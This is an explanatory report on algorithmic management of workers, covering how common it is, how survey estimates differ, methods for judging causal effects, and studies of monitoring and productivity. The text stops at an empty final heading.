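# How algorithmic management affects workers and their bargaining power: the evidence and how to judge it

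## What algorithmic management is and how many workers are under it

Algorithmic management is the use of software to fully or partly carry out a manager's tasks: assigning work, setting shifts, monitoring and evaluating performance, disciplining workers and setting pay. The term was first used for ride-hailing and food delivery, where an app replaces the supervisor, but it now covers ordinary employment too. *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), from Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, reports that the practice is most common in finance and real estate, information and communications, and transport and storage, and much less common in education, agriculture and construction.

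*Algorithmic management and digital monitoring of work*, from the European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, defines algorithmic management as any computer-programmed procedure that coordinates labour in an organisation, with or without AI. The distinction matters legally because the EU's AI Act binds only systems that meet its own definition of AI, and some management tools do not (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026, *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*). A script that assigns shifts by seniority is algorithmic management, but a chatbot that a clerk uses to translate a letter is not, because it doesn't manage anyone. Headlines about AI at work mostly concern tools like the chatbot. For example, the European Commission's *Survey results show that one in three EU workers use AI tools* (2025) reports that 30% of workers use AI tools in their jobs,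 which doesn't measure how many are managed by software.

### The functions

The most detailed list of what such software does is in *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, a paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. The list has 15 uses, which fall under instruction, monitoring and evaluation.

Instruction covers software that allocates activities, assigns clients to workers or spells out how to do a task. The OECD also counts the allocation of work schedules as instruction, but scheduling deserves separate treatment because it determines when people work, and so how much they earn in a week, rather than what they do at work. The most contested form of scheduling is just-in-time scheduling, in which an employer sets or changes shifts at short notice to match forecast customer demand.

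Monitoring software can record whether a worker has finished an activity, how long and how fast she worked, where she was, what she said on the phone or wrote in an email and in what tone, and whether she seems tired or is working safely. Researchers often call this electronic performance monitoring. Evaluation and discipline begin when the employer uses these records to set targets, reward or sanction workers, or rank them on a leaderboard.

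None of the 15 items is specifically about algorithmic pay-setting, in which software decides what a given worker is offered for a given task or period. The closest is rewarding good performance. Platforms made the practice familiar, but conventional employers can also use it by tying a bonus to a score.

Researchers disagree about whether monitoring alone counts as algorithmic management. The OECD includes collecting data on workers, even if no software processes the data afterwards. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for software that controls or coordinates work, and treats monitoring as related but separate. One argument for the wider definition is that supervision has always been part of a manager's job. But it puts an electronic time clock in the same category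 as a program that drafts dismissals, which matters a good deal when counting how many workers are under algorithmic management.

### A warehouse pace tracker, step by step

A hypothetical pace tracker in a warehouse shows how the functions of algorithmic management work together. All the numbers in this example are invented.

A picker takes an item off a shelf and scans its barcode with a handheld device. The device records the worker's number, the item, the shelf, and the time to the second in a database. The employer needs the scan anyway to track stock, so using it to monitor the worker costs almost nothing extra.

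Next the software computes a rate by dividing the number of scans by the time spent on the task. If the picker scans 180 items in two hours, her rate is 90 an hour. But suppose a broken-down truck blocked her aisle for 12 of those minutes. If the software leaves those minutes out, it divides 180 by 1.8 hours and her rate is 100. Whoever set up the system chose which gaps to leave out and how long a pause may last before it counts as idle time, and nobody can tell from the rate alone what they chose.

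The software then compares the rate with a quota, the amount of work required per hour or shift. If the quota is 100, the picker either meets it exactly or falls 10% short, depending on how those 12 minutes are counted. An employer can also set a relative quota, for instance by flagging the slowest 5% of 400 pickers each week. The software then flags 20 people every week however fast the group works, and a picker who keeps a steady pace can be flagged because her colleagues sped up.

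Another rule sets what happens when a worker misses the quota. For example, three days below quota within two weeks might trigger a draft warning with the worker's name, the dates and the rates already filled in.

Finally, the draft appears on a supervisor's screen, and he confirms it or cancels it with a reason code. Formally, a person made the decision, but how much he contributed depends on whether the screen shows him the information about the truck and how much trouble cancelling would cause him. A supervisor with forty drafts to clear before lunch will probably confirm most of them.

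This chain requires only a division, a comparison and a counter. It would still count as four separate tools on the OECD's list, because the employer tracks the completion of activities, tracks speed, sets targets and sanctions poor performance.

### From fixed rules to language models

Many systems in use are rules of this kind. Newer ones handle material that is hard to write rules for, especially speech. A large language model, the technology behind chatbots, can score a call transcript against a list of criteria and draft feedback for the agent, or suggest a reply during the call.

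Call-centre supervisors used to listen to a sample of calls, but AI software can now score all of them. Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, surveyed more than 700 call-centre workers in Britain in November 2025. In telecoms and finance, 81.3% of agents worked under constant voice recording, which typically included sentiment analysis, an automated estimate of the attitude or emotion in what people say. Union representatives from eight call centres said in interviews that the resulting scores could move the variable part of pay by up to 40%. That figure is a maximum reported by representatives, not a measured average, but their accounts do show monitoring, evaluation and pay linked in one system.

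An agent's call score is also harder to dispute than a picker's scan rate, because the picker can count her own scans, while the agent may have nothing to recompute. Some workers reported drops in their scores that nobody explained, and Pannini and Benassi found that many managers had only a limited understanding of how the scoring worked. The vendors said the software analyses only the technical content of a conversation, but many of the representatives suspected that accent might count too.

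### What gives a warning its force

A warning matters because it may lead to dismissal. How much a worker would then lose depends on what economists call her outside option, meaning what she would get if the job ended, whether another job, a benefit payment or a period of searching with no income. She can take a warning fairly calmly if several warehouses on the same bus route are hiring at the same wage. But if hers is the only large employer in town, she will work faster or accept a shift she would otherwise have turned down.

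The employer also has an outside option, which is to leave the job unfilled or find and train someone else. This is expensive when few people apply or the job takes months to learn. Bargaining power is one side's ability to get better terms because the other would lose by refusing. Workers who have little of it individually can still have it as a group, because an employer can't replace four hundred pickers as quickly as it can replace one.

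Software can shift this balance without changing anyone's wage. For example, on-screen instructions that let a newcomer work at full speed within days make an experienced worker cheaper to replace.

### How many workers: from 2% to 90%

Published estimates of how common algorithmic management is range from about 2% to 90%. The surveys behind them are large and recent, and the estimates differ mostly because researchers counted different things.

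The 90% figure comes from an employer survey reported in *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025). Mid-level managers answered for over 6,000 firms in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. A firm counts as an adopter if it has at least one of the 15 tools. The adoption rate is 90% in the United States, 79% on average in the four European countries (from 76% in Italy to 81% in France) and 40% in Japan. The OECD itself attributes the high rates to its broad definition.

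The American figure would remain high under a much stricter definition, because more than three-quarters of the American managers reported ten or more of the 15 tools. The European figure would shrink, because 69% of firms in the four European countries have tools that instruct and 67% have tools that monitor, but only 35% have tools that evaluate. Software for sanctioning poor performance, the part of the pace tracker that workers are most likely to fear, is even rarer. Its adoption rate across all the countries is 14%, compared with 23% for software that rewards good performance.

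The 2% figure comes from workers' answers to the AIM-WORK survey, which the Joint Research Centre designed. In late 2024 and early 2025, interviewers telephoned a random sample of mobile numbers in all 27 EU countries and reached 70,316 people. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues estimate from the survey that 24% of EU workers have their working time allocated automatically. Monitoring is more common, with employers digitally recording the working hours of 37% and the arrivals and departures of 36%.

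The same researchers sorted workers by the combination of tools they face. About 2% are under "full platformisation", meaning they face every form of digital monitoring and algorithmic management in the survey. Around 7% are under a physical form, in which software tracks where people are and directs their work. Most of these jobs are in mining, transport and logistics, and a picker with a scanner would be a typical case. Another 9% or so are under an informational form, in which software tracks activity and evaluates performance, most often in finance and insurance. The full and physical forms are associated with more stress and less autonomy, but the informational form apparently is not. A further 6% of workers use no digital tools at all, and 33% use them without being monitored or managed through them. The remaining 61% or so of EU workers are under at least a partial form of platformisation.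 Writers can therefore cite 2%, 24%, 37% or 61% from the same survey, depending on which definition suits their argument.

Eurofound's numbers are lower than most of these. They come from the European Working Conditions Survey 2024, which conducted over 36,600 face-to-face interviews in 35 countries. Among employees in the EU, 19% said a program monitors their performance, 18% said one assigns their tasks, and 10% said one sets their hours. Eurofound excludes the self-employed and acknowledges that algorithmic management includes more than these three functions. The figures do not cover discipline or pay. Eurofound's *Prevalence of algorithmic management in the EU by sector (%)* (2026), which breaks the results down by industry, counts a worker if a program performs the function in question to a large extent or to some extent.

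Using the same survey, the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), puts the share of EU workers affected by algorithmic management much higher, at 42.3%. The three percentages above add up to 47, so if the 42.3% covered only those three functions, hardly anyone would be under two at once. That seems unlikely, because task allocation and performance monitoring are concentrated in the same sectors and occupations. More likely, the 42.3% rests on a wider set of questions. It may partly measure how digital work is in general, since it is highest in Denmark, at 70%, and lowest in Greece, at 27%. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues, by contrast, find platformisation more common in eastern and southern Europe, with Spain, Poland, Ireland and Romania leading on algorithmic management. For a national regulator, this is a bigger problem than the disagreement about levels, because the choice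 of source determines whether the country ranks high or low.

The newest figures also come from companies. On 14 October 2026 the Commission published a Flash Eurobarometer, a quick opinion poll, on small and medium-sized enterprises and mid-caps, which are somewhat larger firms. According to EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026), the poll covered AI together with algorithmic management, which it defined as any digital system that helps managers run the workforce or decide on tasks, shifts, performance or staffing, even if it only makes recommendations. Among the companies surveyed, 42% use such systems and another 21% plan to.

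The 42% of surveyed companies that use AI or algorithmic management tools may include some that don't use them to manage staff. *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (The Brussels Times, 2026) gives each use as a share of the companies that already use the tools. The most common use is customer service and client relations (47%), which need not involve managing staff, followed by monitoring performance and productivity (36%) and logistics, planning and staff scheduling (30%). EUbusiness presents the 36% as a share of all the companies interviewed, but that cannot be right, because the 47% using the tools for customer service would then exceed the 42% using them for any purpose. About 15% of the surveyed companies (36% of 42%) therefore use AI or algorithmic management to monitor performance, and about 13% use it for planning and scheduling.

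Ninety percent of the companies also say that people make the decisions, and both outlets report a figure of 2% for fully automated decisions. The owner of the pace tracker could truthfully say that people make the decisions too, because a supervisor confirms each warning. The 2% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often software influences what happens to a worker.

### Why the figures differ, and which one to use

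Much of the gap between the 90% figure and the worker surveys arises because the 90% is a share of firms, while the surveys give shares of workers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten firms have 100 employees each, and nine of them each use one tool that covers 20 employees. Then 90% of firms have adopted algorithmic management, but 18% of workers are under it. Converting one figure into the other requires knowing how many people each tool covers.

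Survey estimates also depend on who answers, because managers report the software their firm has, while workers report only the software they notice. If a program draws up the rota and a supervisor posts it, workers may well think the supervisor wrote it, so worker surveys probably miss some of these systems. Managers miss some too, especially in large firms where another department runs the software.

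Estimates of automated scheduling in the EU can vary widely with the wording of the survey question. In AIM-WORK, 24% of workers reported that their working time was allocated automatically, while in the European Working Conditions Survey, conducted within about a year of it, 10% of employees reported that a program determined their hours. An employee whose supervisor edits a software-made rota might answer the two questions differently. Some of the gap could also arise because the second figure covers employees only, and because people can answer differently by telephone and face to face. An accurate statement about automated scheduling in the EU would give the range and name both surveys.

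Estimates can vary even more depending on which workers are surveyed. In a survey by Eurofound and the European Labour Authority of people who do professional work remotely through online platforms, three-quarters reported constant time tracking, according to WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026). That is about twice the share of all EU workers whose hours employers record digitally (37%), but remote platform workers are a small group.

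A reader who starts from the question can match it to a figure as follows.

| Question | Figure | Who answered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many firms have at least one tool of any kind? | 90% in the US, 79% on average in four European countries, 40% in Japan | Mid-level managers | OECD |
| How many smaller EU companies use AI or algorithmic management to monitor performance? | About 15% (36% of the 42% that use either) | Companies | The Brussels Times |
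| How many EU employees have a program monitoring their performance, or allocating their tasks? | 19% and 18% | Employees | Eurofound |
| How many people in the EU have their working time set by software? | 10% to 24%, depending on the wording | Workers | Eurofound; Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues |
| How many EU workers are under every form at once? | About 2% | Workers | Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues |

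A legislator estimating how many firms a new duty would cover needs the employer figures. A labour inspectorate or union estimating how many people are exposed needs the worker figures, preferably for the specific function at issue, because rules on scheduling and on performance monitoring would protect different people. None of the headline figures are suitable for pay-setting, because the surveys touch on automatic rewards and penalties but do not separately measure software that sets an individual worker's pay rate.

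These numbers also don't show a trend, because the 24% for 2025 is a share of workers and the 42% for 2026 is a share of companies. The worker surveys date from 2024 and early 2025, before much of the recent spread of language models, so they may well understate the kind of scoring that call-centre staff now describe.

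## How to tell whether the system caused a change

The AIM-WORK survey found a link between some forms of algorithmic management and stress. The software may make jobs worse, or employers may install it in jobs that were already worse. Riso, Adăscăliței and Oosterwijk (2025), in *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue*, a literature review for Eurofound, note that automated task allocation, scheduling and monitoring are more common among clerical workers and machine operators, who may have less say over their work anyway. A survey taken at a single moment can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of the job.

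### What to settle before reading a result

The question "does algorithmic management harm workers?" is too broad for any study to answer. An assessor has to decide which function to examine, what to compare it with, over what period and for which workers.

An employer can introduce a quota, an automatic warning or a scanner that records pace without introducing the other two. A study of a warehouse that introduced all three together estimates their joint effect, which is little help to a regulator who wants to ban the warnings but allow the scanners.

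The comparison matters just as much, since a pace tracker might replace an older tracker, a supervisor with a clipboard, or nothing. In *Let Me Check on You*, Nikolova (2026) asked 2,172 Dutch adults to rate a workplace whose safety supervision came from people, from AI alone, or from both. Respondents expected less job satisfaction with AI alone than with people, and keeping human supervisors alongside the AI hardly helped. These results are evidence about replacing or supplementing a human supervisor, but not about introducing AI where nobody was supervising before.

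A study that stops a month after launch will measure workers who are still learning the system, and will probably miss injuries that build up slowly. If pickers speed up when management announces the tracker, the weeks between the announcement and the launch don't show normal work, so the "before" period should end at the announcement.

Finally, most studies estimate the average effect at the sites that got the system, and the effect at other sites may be different. An average over sites can also differ from an average over workers. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Difference-in-Differences Designs* with the American states that expanded public health insurance in 2014. California gets 4.5% of the weight in an average over those states, but 27.7% in an average over their working-age adults. Similarly, if a retailer has one enormous warehouse and twenty small ones,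 an average over sites gives the enormous one no more weight than each small one.

### Two warehouses

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company installs a pace tracker in one warehouse and not in another. Over the next year, picks per hour rise from 100 to 112 in the tracked warehouse and from 100 to 105 in the untracked one. Something other than the tracker, perhaps lighter goods, raised the pace in the untracked warehouse by 5, and it presumably did the same in the tracked one. The method called difference-in-differences subtracts it:

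(112 − 100) − (105 − 100) = 7

This comparison works only if the tracked warehouse would also have gained 5 without the tracker, an assumption known as parallel trends. Nobody can observe this directly, but an assessor can check whether the two warehouses changed by similar amounts in earlier years. If the tracked one was already gaining more, the estimate of 7 is doubtful.

Pickers who were there in both periods gained 7 picks an hour in the tracked warehouse and 5 in the untracked one, a difference of 2. The other 5 picks of the 7-pick difference between the warehouses' overall gains come from who left and who was hired. Suppose the tracked warehouse had 100 pickers, and the 20 who left had averaged 80 picks an hour. The 80 who stayed went from an average of 105 to 112, and the 20 replacements also average 112. The warehouse average rose by 12, from 100 to 112, although those who stayed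 sped up by only 7. In the untracked warehouse, the people who left and their replacements were about as fast as those who stayed, so turnover made no difference.

Which number is right depends on the question. For an owner asking how the tracker changed the warehouse's output, the answer is 7 if the tracker caused the turnover, for example by generating warnings that pushed slow pickers out. If the workers left because a rival opened across the road, the tracker did not cause the 5. A union asking how much faster its members now work should start from the 2. Neither number measures what happened to the 20 who left.

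Even the 2 is unreliable, because the pickers who stayed in the tracked warehouse are those who could keep up, while nothing comparable filtered the pickers in the untracked one. Researchers call this problem selection, meaning that the groups differ for reasons other than the effect under study. When it arises because people drop out of the data, they call it attrition. The best remedy is to follow everyone who was on the payroll at the start, including those who leave, which is impossible for picks per hour but feasible for earnings and health.

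When the data cover different people in each period, many standard methods assume that the make-up of each group stays the same. *Difference-in-Differences with Compositional Changes* (Sant'Anna and Xu, 2023) provides a test of that assumption and a method that doesn't need it, though its estimates are less precise. The method can adjust only for characteristics in the data, so a researcher with no record of how fast people worked before the tracker was introduced can't fully correct the comparison.

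Safelite, the largest installer of car glass in the United States, moved its installers from hourly wages to pay per window in 1994 and 1995. In *Performance Pay and Productivity*, Lazear (1996) reported that output per worker rose by 36%, but by only 20% when he compared the same installers before and after the change. He attributed the rest largely to the firm keeping and attracting more productive people. The journal version (Lazear, 2000) gives the total as 44%, mostly because the earlier figures are differences in logarithms. A difference of 0.36 equals a rise of about 43%, and 0.20 equals a rise of about 22%.

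### Which designs to trust, and for what

**Randomised trials inside firms** are the strongest evidence of cause. If a lottery decides which sites get the system, sites where work was already hard are equally likely to end up in either group. But slow workers may still leave afterwards, which changes who is being compared, and a trial that introduces a tracker and a bonus together can't separate their effects. Randomising workers within one building can also distort the comparison, because pickers without the tracker may speed up when they see colleagues getting warnings.

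Randomized trials are rare because researchers can seldom rearrange a real workplace. *Toward human-centered AI management* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2024) proposes using online marketplaces for small paid tasks instead. Researchers can study real work there and assign workers at random, but these workers have no lasting tie to an employer and never meet their colleagues.

In a **staggered rollout**, a firm introduces the system at different sites on different dates, and the sites still waiting serve as the comparison. The weakness is that managers choose the order, so the early sites may differ from the later ones. Safelite, for instance, started in its lower-wage areas.

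Baker and colleagues warn that the regressions researchers long used for staggered rollouts can produce an effect with the wrong sign, because they partly compare late sites with sites that already have the system. As an invented example, suppose the system raises pace by 2 in its first year at a site and by another 4 in its second. If a second site adopts the system a year after the first, its pace rises by 2 that year while the first site's rises by 4. Comparing the two gives an effect of −2, even though the system raised pace at both. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing each adopting site only with sites that don't yet have the system, and then averaging the results.

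**Changes in law** provide roughly as good evidence as rollouts. The legislature, rather than the employer, decides who is affected, and the law covers firms that would never have let a researcher in. But legislatures also have reasons for their choices, so states that pass a law may already differ from those that don't. Of the 22 states that expanded public health insurance in 2014, four were in the South, compared with seven of the ten that never expanded it. A state that limits warehouse quotas may differ from its neighbours in union strength or in injuries. In addition, a study of a law that restricts a system measures the effect of making employers loosen it, which may not be the reverse of the effect of introducing it.

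**Worker surveys** are much weaker evidence of cause, but they are often the only source on stress or autonomy, which payroll records don't contain. Surveys that question the same people repeatedly are better than one-time surveys. Surveys of current staff only miss everyone who quit, and Dong and colleagues add that workers who feel insecure may overstate their satisfaction if they suspect the employer is watching.

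**Experiments with hypothetical jobs** randomise perfectly, but they measure responses to imagined situations. People tend to overestimate how strongly and for how long a change would upset them, and those who have never had an AI manager may be answering from press coverage. Using these experiments to put a price on a job feature is particularly risky. *Comparing Methods to Estimate Valuations of Job Attributes* (Feld, Nagy and Osman, 2020) found that the value job seekers in Egypt placed on the same features varied substantially with the method of asking. The method still has some value, since Nikolova cites earlier work in which answers to such scenarios often matched real decisions closely. It is more reliable for showing which features people prefer than how strongly they prefer them.

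According to Dong and colleagues, studies based on hypothetical scenarios tend to overstate negative reactions to AI management, while case studies of workplaces that already use it tend to overstate positive ones. A finding that appears in both kinds of study is therefore more credible than one that appears in only one.

### How the usual errors show themselves

*Bundling* means that the system arrived together with something else, such as new pay rates or extra staff. It can be detected by comparing the dates of the changes. At Safelite, new management took over shortly before the pay change. Lazear could account for this only because the rollout took about 18 months, which let him control for whatever changed across the whole company in a given month. If the new managers had also tightened supervision at each site as it switched to the new pay, no regression could have separated the two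 effects. An assessor should ask for a list of everything that changed at the site within six months of launch.

If firms adopt algorithmic management where work is already hard, injuries or resignations will have been high or rising before launch. This can make the system look more or less harmful than it is. For example, a firm that installs a system after an unusually bad year will probably see improvement even if the system has no effect.

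Researchers can detect *attrition* by comparing the number of people in the study with the payroll on the first day, and the earlier records of those who left with those of the people who stayed. At Safelite, paid sick hours fell by almost 60% after the switch because the people who took the most sick leave had left. Lazear found virtually no change for any given worker, so the lower average was not a sign of better health or stronger motivation.

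*Output may rise only in the work the system counts.* Researchers interviewed for GAO's *Digital Surveillance* (2025), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, pointed out that some tools miss reading, research and time spent helping others. A warning sign is that the tracked measure jumps while untracked ones, such as wrong items shipped or customer complaints, stay flat or get worse. Safelite guarded against this by making installers redo faulty work on their own time and pay for the replacement glass.

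*Effects can fade* once the novelty wears off, so a figure for each month since launch is more useful than an average over the whole study. At Safelite the gain apparently grew from 29% at the switch to 55% a year later, which Lazear took as evidence against a novelty effect. But he did not compare each worker with his own earlier performance in that calculation, and he concedes in a footnote that the growth may partly reflect slow workers leaving.

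The hardest error to spot comes from firms deciding which studies happen. Safelite's management supplied the data for Lazear's study, which is normal and doesn't suggest wrongdoing. But a company whose system failed has less reason to invite an economist in, and one that dislikes the results may be able to block their publication. Nothing in a single study will reveal this. An assessor can ask whether the firm could veto publication and whether the researchers registered their plan in advance, and can check whether studies using employers' data report more positive results than studies using government records.

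### What reviewers say about the evidence

Reviewers have found weaknesses in the literature as a whole. GAO assessed 182 relevant studies from 2020 to 2024 and excluded 60, a third of them, because their methods weren't appropriate or rigorous enough. It also listed limitations in the 122 it kept, including reliance on self-reports, few clinical measures of health and a lack of studies that follow people over time.

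Counting the studies for and against doesn't show whether a system caused a change. In GAO's review, 13 studies found that digital surveillance can reduce the risk of injury and four found that it can increase it. But many of the 13 concern safety devices, such as wristbands that detect unsafe movements on building sites, and provide very little evidence about trackers that enforce quotas.

*Algorithmic management and AI-based systems as a new form of work organisation* (2025), by PEROSH, a network of European occupational safety institutes, reviews 33 papers selected from 641 database records, plus six institutional reports. Each paper had to contribute direct evidence, but interviews and case studies counted, so not all 39 sources estimate cause and effect. PEROSH dropped a planned statistical analysis of its own because other researchers had already used the suitable European surveys.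 Several papers that seem to confirm one another may therefore rest on the same few datasets.

Measurement is another weakness. *Algorithmic management in the gig economy* (Kadolkar, Kepes and Subramony, 2024) describes a fragmented literature in which researchers disagree about what algorithmic management is and how to measure it. In a later review, Riso and colleagues find the same problem in the large workplace surveys.

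### From fixed rules to AI managers

Much of this evidence comes from systems with fixed rules, or from systems whose type isn't reported. The findings should carry over best to machine-learning systems when workers are responding to the consequences of their scores. A picker who hurries because three slow days bring a warning will hurry whether her score came from simple division or a neural network.

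Effects that depend on how people feel about being judged by a machine are less certain. Riso and colleagues describe an experiment by Margalit and Raviv (2024) in which 1,500 workers on Amazon's online task marketplace received identical praise from either an algorithm or a human manager. Those praised by the algorithm put in less effort and did poorer work. On the same marketplace, Dong and colleagues found no significant difference between AI and human management in performance, motivation, perceived fairness or commitment. The results may not conflict, because Dong and colleagues had only 504 participants and could have missed a small effect. Both experiments predate current AI models, although Nikolova's respondents in 2026 still rated jobs lower if they involved AI supervision.

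AI also makes it harder to define the system being studied. A fixed rule stays the same until somebody edits it, but Riso and colleagues note that AI-driven tools can adapt as workers' behaviour changes. An effect that grows over a year might come from the workers, the software or a vendor's update, and researchers can't distinguish these causes unless they record which version was running at each point. Very little in the older studies applies to tasks that fixed rules never handled well, such as judging the tone of a phone call.

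## Effects on productivity

Productivity is output per hour worked, such as the picks per hour in the two-warehouse example. Employers often buy monitoring software to raise it, but the evidence on whether this works looks contradictory. A 2022 meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) by the management researcher Daniel Ravid and colleagues combined 94 samples with 23,461 people and found no evidence that electronic performance monitoring improves performance. Ravid also says in Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity* that there is very little evidence that merely introducing monitoring raises productivity. Yet researchers working inside particular firms found that restaurants took in more money, hospital staff cleaned their hands more often and minibus owners earned more once monitoring began.

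These findings can be reconciled if monitoring raises productivity in some workplaces and lowers it in others, which can produce an average effect near zero. The pooled data fit this explanation much better than the alternative that monitoring never matters.

### What the meta-analyses measured

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), an earlier draft of the meta-analysis, describes the method. Its figures, drawn from 73 samples with 17,512 people, are not the final ones. The researchers expressed each study's result as a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely monitoring and performance are related. They corrected the correlations for unreliable measurement and averaged them, giving larger samples more weight. They separated comparisons of monitored and unmonitored people from comparisons of different kinds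 of monitoring.

In the draft, 37 samples compared the performance of monitored and unmonitored people. The average correlation between monitoring and performance was 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.12. The correlation was 0.11 for performance on core tasks alone, which is small but distinguishable from zero, and −0.01 for learning and for contributions outside the core tasks.

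The spread around the average matters more. Ravid and colleagues estimated that 80% of the true correlations lie between −0.18 and 0.28. Suppose, as an invented example, that half the workers in a study are monitored and that the standard deviation of output, a measure of how much workers differ, is 20% of the average. A correlation of 0.05 then means that monitored workers produce about 2% more than the others. At the low end of the range they produce about 7% less, and at the high end about 12% more. A 7% gain at one firm is therefore consistent with the meta-analysis.

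A second meta-analysis, *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022), found an average correlation of −0.01 between electronic monitoring and performance. The correlation was slightly higher in the field (0.04) than in the laboratory (−0.03), but neither figure is distinguishable from zero. Only three of the 63 studies were experiments in a real workplace. In one of the laboratory studies, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. Half of the 63 studies dated from 2009 or earlier.

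Siegel and colleagues also left out studies of hand-hygiene sensors in hospitals, because cleaning one's hands is a single, well-defined behaviour and most jobs consist of many. This is reasonable for a study of work in general, but it means the average excludes a setting where monitoring had a large effect.

### Theft in restaurants and risky driving in minibuses

Some of the clearest gains come from jobs where workers could do something costly without the employer noticing. A restaurant server, for example, can take a customer's cash and then cancel the sale in the till. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) studies software that searches till records for such patterns and sends managers a weekly report on the servers responsible. Five American chains introduced it at 392 restaurants on different dates. These dates depended mainly on the travel schedule of the vendor's installation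 team, so the restaurants with the most theft didn't systematically go first.

Detected theft fell by 22%, or $24 per restaurant per week, while revenue rose by $2,975 a week, about 7%. The extra revenue is more than 120 times the drop in detected theft, so most of it needs another explanation. Pierce and colleagues argue that servers, who depend heavily on tips, made up for the lost income by selling more and serving customers better. Tips also rose slightly as a share of the bill, which supports this account. But the software reports only the most blatant theft, so some of the extra revenue may be money that servers used to pocket, which would make the owner richer without the restaurant serving any more meals.

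Staff turnover explains little of the gain. The same servers sold about $2 more per hour after the software arrived, and the published version of *Cleaning House* (2015) also attributes the improvement mainly to changed behaviour. Both versions predate the corrections for staggered rollouts that Baker and colleagues recommend. The older method may have understated the fall in theft, because that fall grew from $7 a week in the first month to $48 in the third.

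Minibus owners in Nairobi hire drivers by the day and set a revenue target. The driver keeps whatever he collects above the target, but the owner pays for repairs, so a driver can collect extra fares by speeding or leaving the road to get around traffic without paying for the damage. For *Monitoring in Small Firms*, Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer (2024) fitted trackers to 255 minibuses and gave a random half of the owners access to the data for six months. Drivers in both groups knew about the trackers, so the experiment measured the effect of letting owners see the data.

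UC Santa Cruz's *Transit systems in Kenya demonstrate some potential upsides of worker monitoring technologies* (2024) reports that owners with access to the tracker lowered the daily target by about 5%, and their drivers took fewer risks. Repair costs fell by roughly 45%, and by the fourth month profit was almost 14% higher. Drivers brought in the same revenue as before but spent about 10% more hours on the road, so revenue per hour of driving fell by about 9%. By the usual definition, the drivers became less productive, even though the tracker benefited owners and possibly pedestrians.

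An earlier version of the study, *Monitoring in Target Contracts* (Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer, 2021), estimated that monitoring made the arrangement worth about $41 more to the owner and $31 (about 7%) less to the driver. Yet 98% of drivers said at the end of the study that they preferred to drive with the monitoring device, because owners trusted them more. The model behind the estimate assigns a dollar value to effort and risk but not to a better relationship with the owner, which may explain why the estimate and the drivers' answers differ.

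### Hand hygiene, and what happened when monitoring ended

The hospital study, by Staats and colleagues (2017), followed more than 5,200 caregivers at 42 hospitals for up to three and a half years. The caregivers wore badges that recorded each time they used a sanitizer dispenser. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing*, dispenser use jumped as soon as monitoring began, while staff without badges did not change their habits. Use kept rising until the twentieth month and then declined. After three years, it was back to its first-month level, still well above the level before monitoring.

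In units that stopped tracking individuals but kept counting how often staff used the dispensers, use fell below its level before the programme started. Hengchen Dai, one of the researchers, suggests in WashU's *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance* that fear of penalties had displaced the caregivers' own motivation, so neither was left when the tracking stopped. She adds that the team had no data on what the caregivers were thinking, so this remains a guess.

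A one-year trial would have missed both the decline and the drop after monitoring ended. The drop means that an employer who tries a tracker and then abandons it may end up worse off than if they had never used one. It also makes it harder to judge a system by switching it off, which is the usual test. If performance then falls, the system may have been helping, or it may have weakened workers' earlier habits.

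### A factory that produced more behind curtains

Monitoring can also suppress useful behaviour. Workers at a phone factory in China had found faster ways to do their jobs but hid them, switching back to the official method whenever a manager walked by. They told students who worked alongside them on the line that hiding an improvement took less effort than explaining it to management. One worker said they could be much more productive if curtains enclosed the whole line.

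In 2009 a Harvard researcher chose two of the factory's 16 data-card lines at random and kept them behind curtains for five months. Output on those lines rose from 216 to 240 defect-free units an hour, while output on the other lines fell from 219 to 218. The curtained lines therefore gained about 25 units, or 11.5%, relative to the others. Adjusting for fixed differences between lines and between days lowers the estimate to 15 to 17 units, or 7% to 8%. The workers earned a flat rate, so they had no financial reason to speed up.

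Two lines are a small sample, even though each had a day crew and a night crew. More importantly, the factory's computers kept recording hourly output and defects behind the curtains. The experiment is therefore evidence against letting managers watch how people work, but not against counting what they produce. A pace tracker that times each scan and flags every pause monitors both how people work and how much they produce.

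### Surveillance without an explanation

*The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance* (Kala and Lyons, 2025) is the best recent trial of monitoring itself. Kala and Lyons hired freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and sorted them into higher and lower performers. They then randomised whether each worker stayed under digital surveillance and whether the message about it gave the worker's performance as the reason. On average, surveillance had no significant effect on output.

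Workers' output depended partly on whether they were told why they did or didn't have to run monitoring software. Clark's *Digital Monitoring is No Substitute for Engaged Management for Remote Work Success* describes a trial with 434 participants. Low performers who had to keep the software running and were given no explanation produced about 17% less than low performers who could turn it off. High performers who could turn it off, but weren't told this was because of their good work, produced about 17% less than those who were still monitored.

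According to Scientific American, high performers' output did not fall when they heard that they had earned the right to work unmonitored. The workers who got no explanation had lost the same software, so their output probably dropped because of the missing explanation rather than the missing surveillance. The trial had six groups, with about 70 people in each if they were equal in size, so the 17% figure is probably imprecise. Freelancers on a short job may also read more into an unexplained message than employees who can ask a colleague what it means.

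### Software that assigns the work

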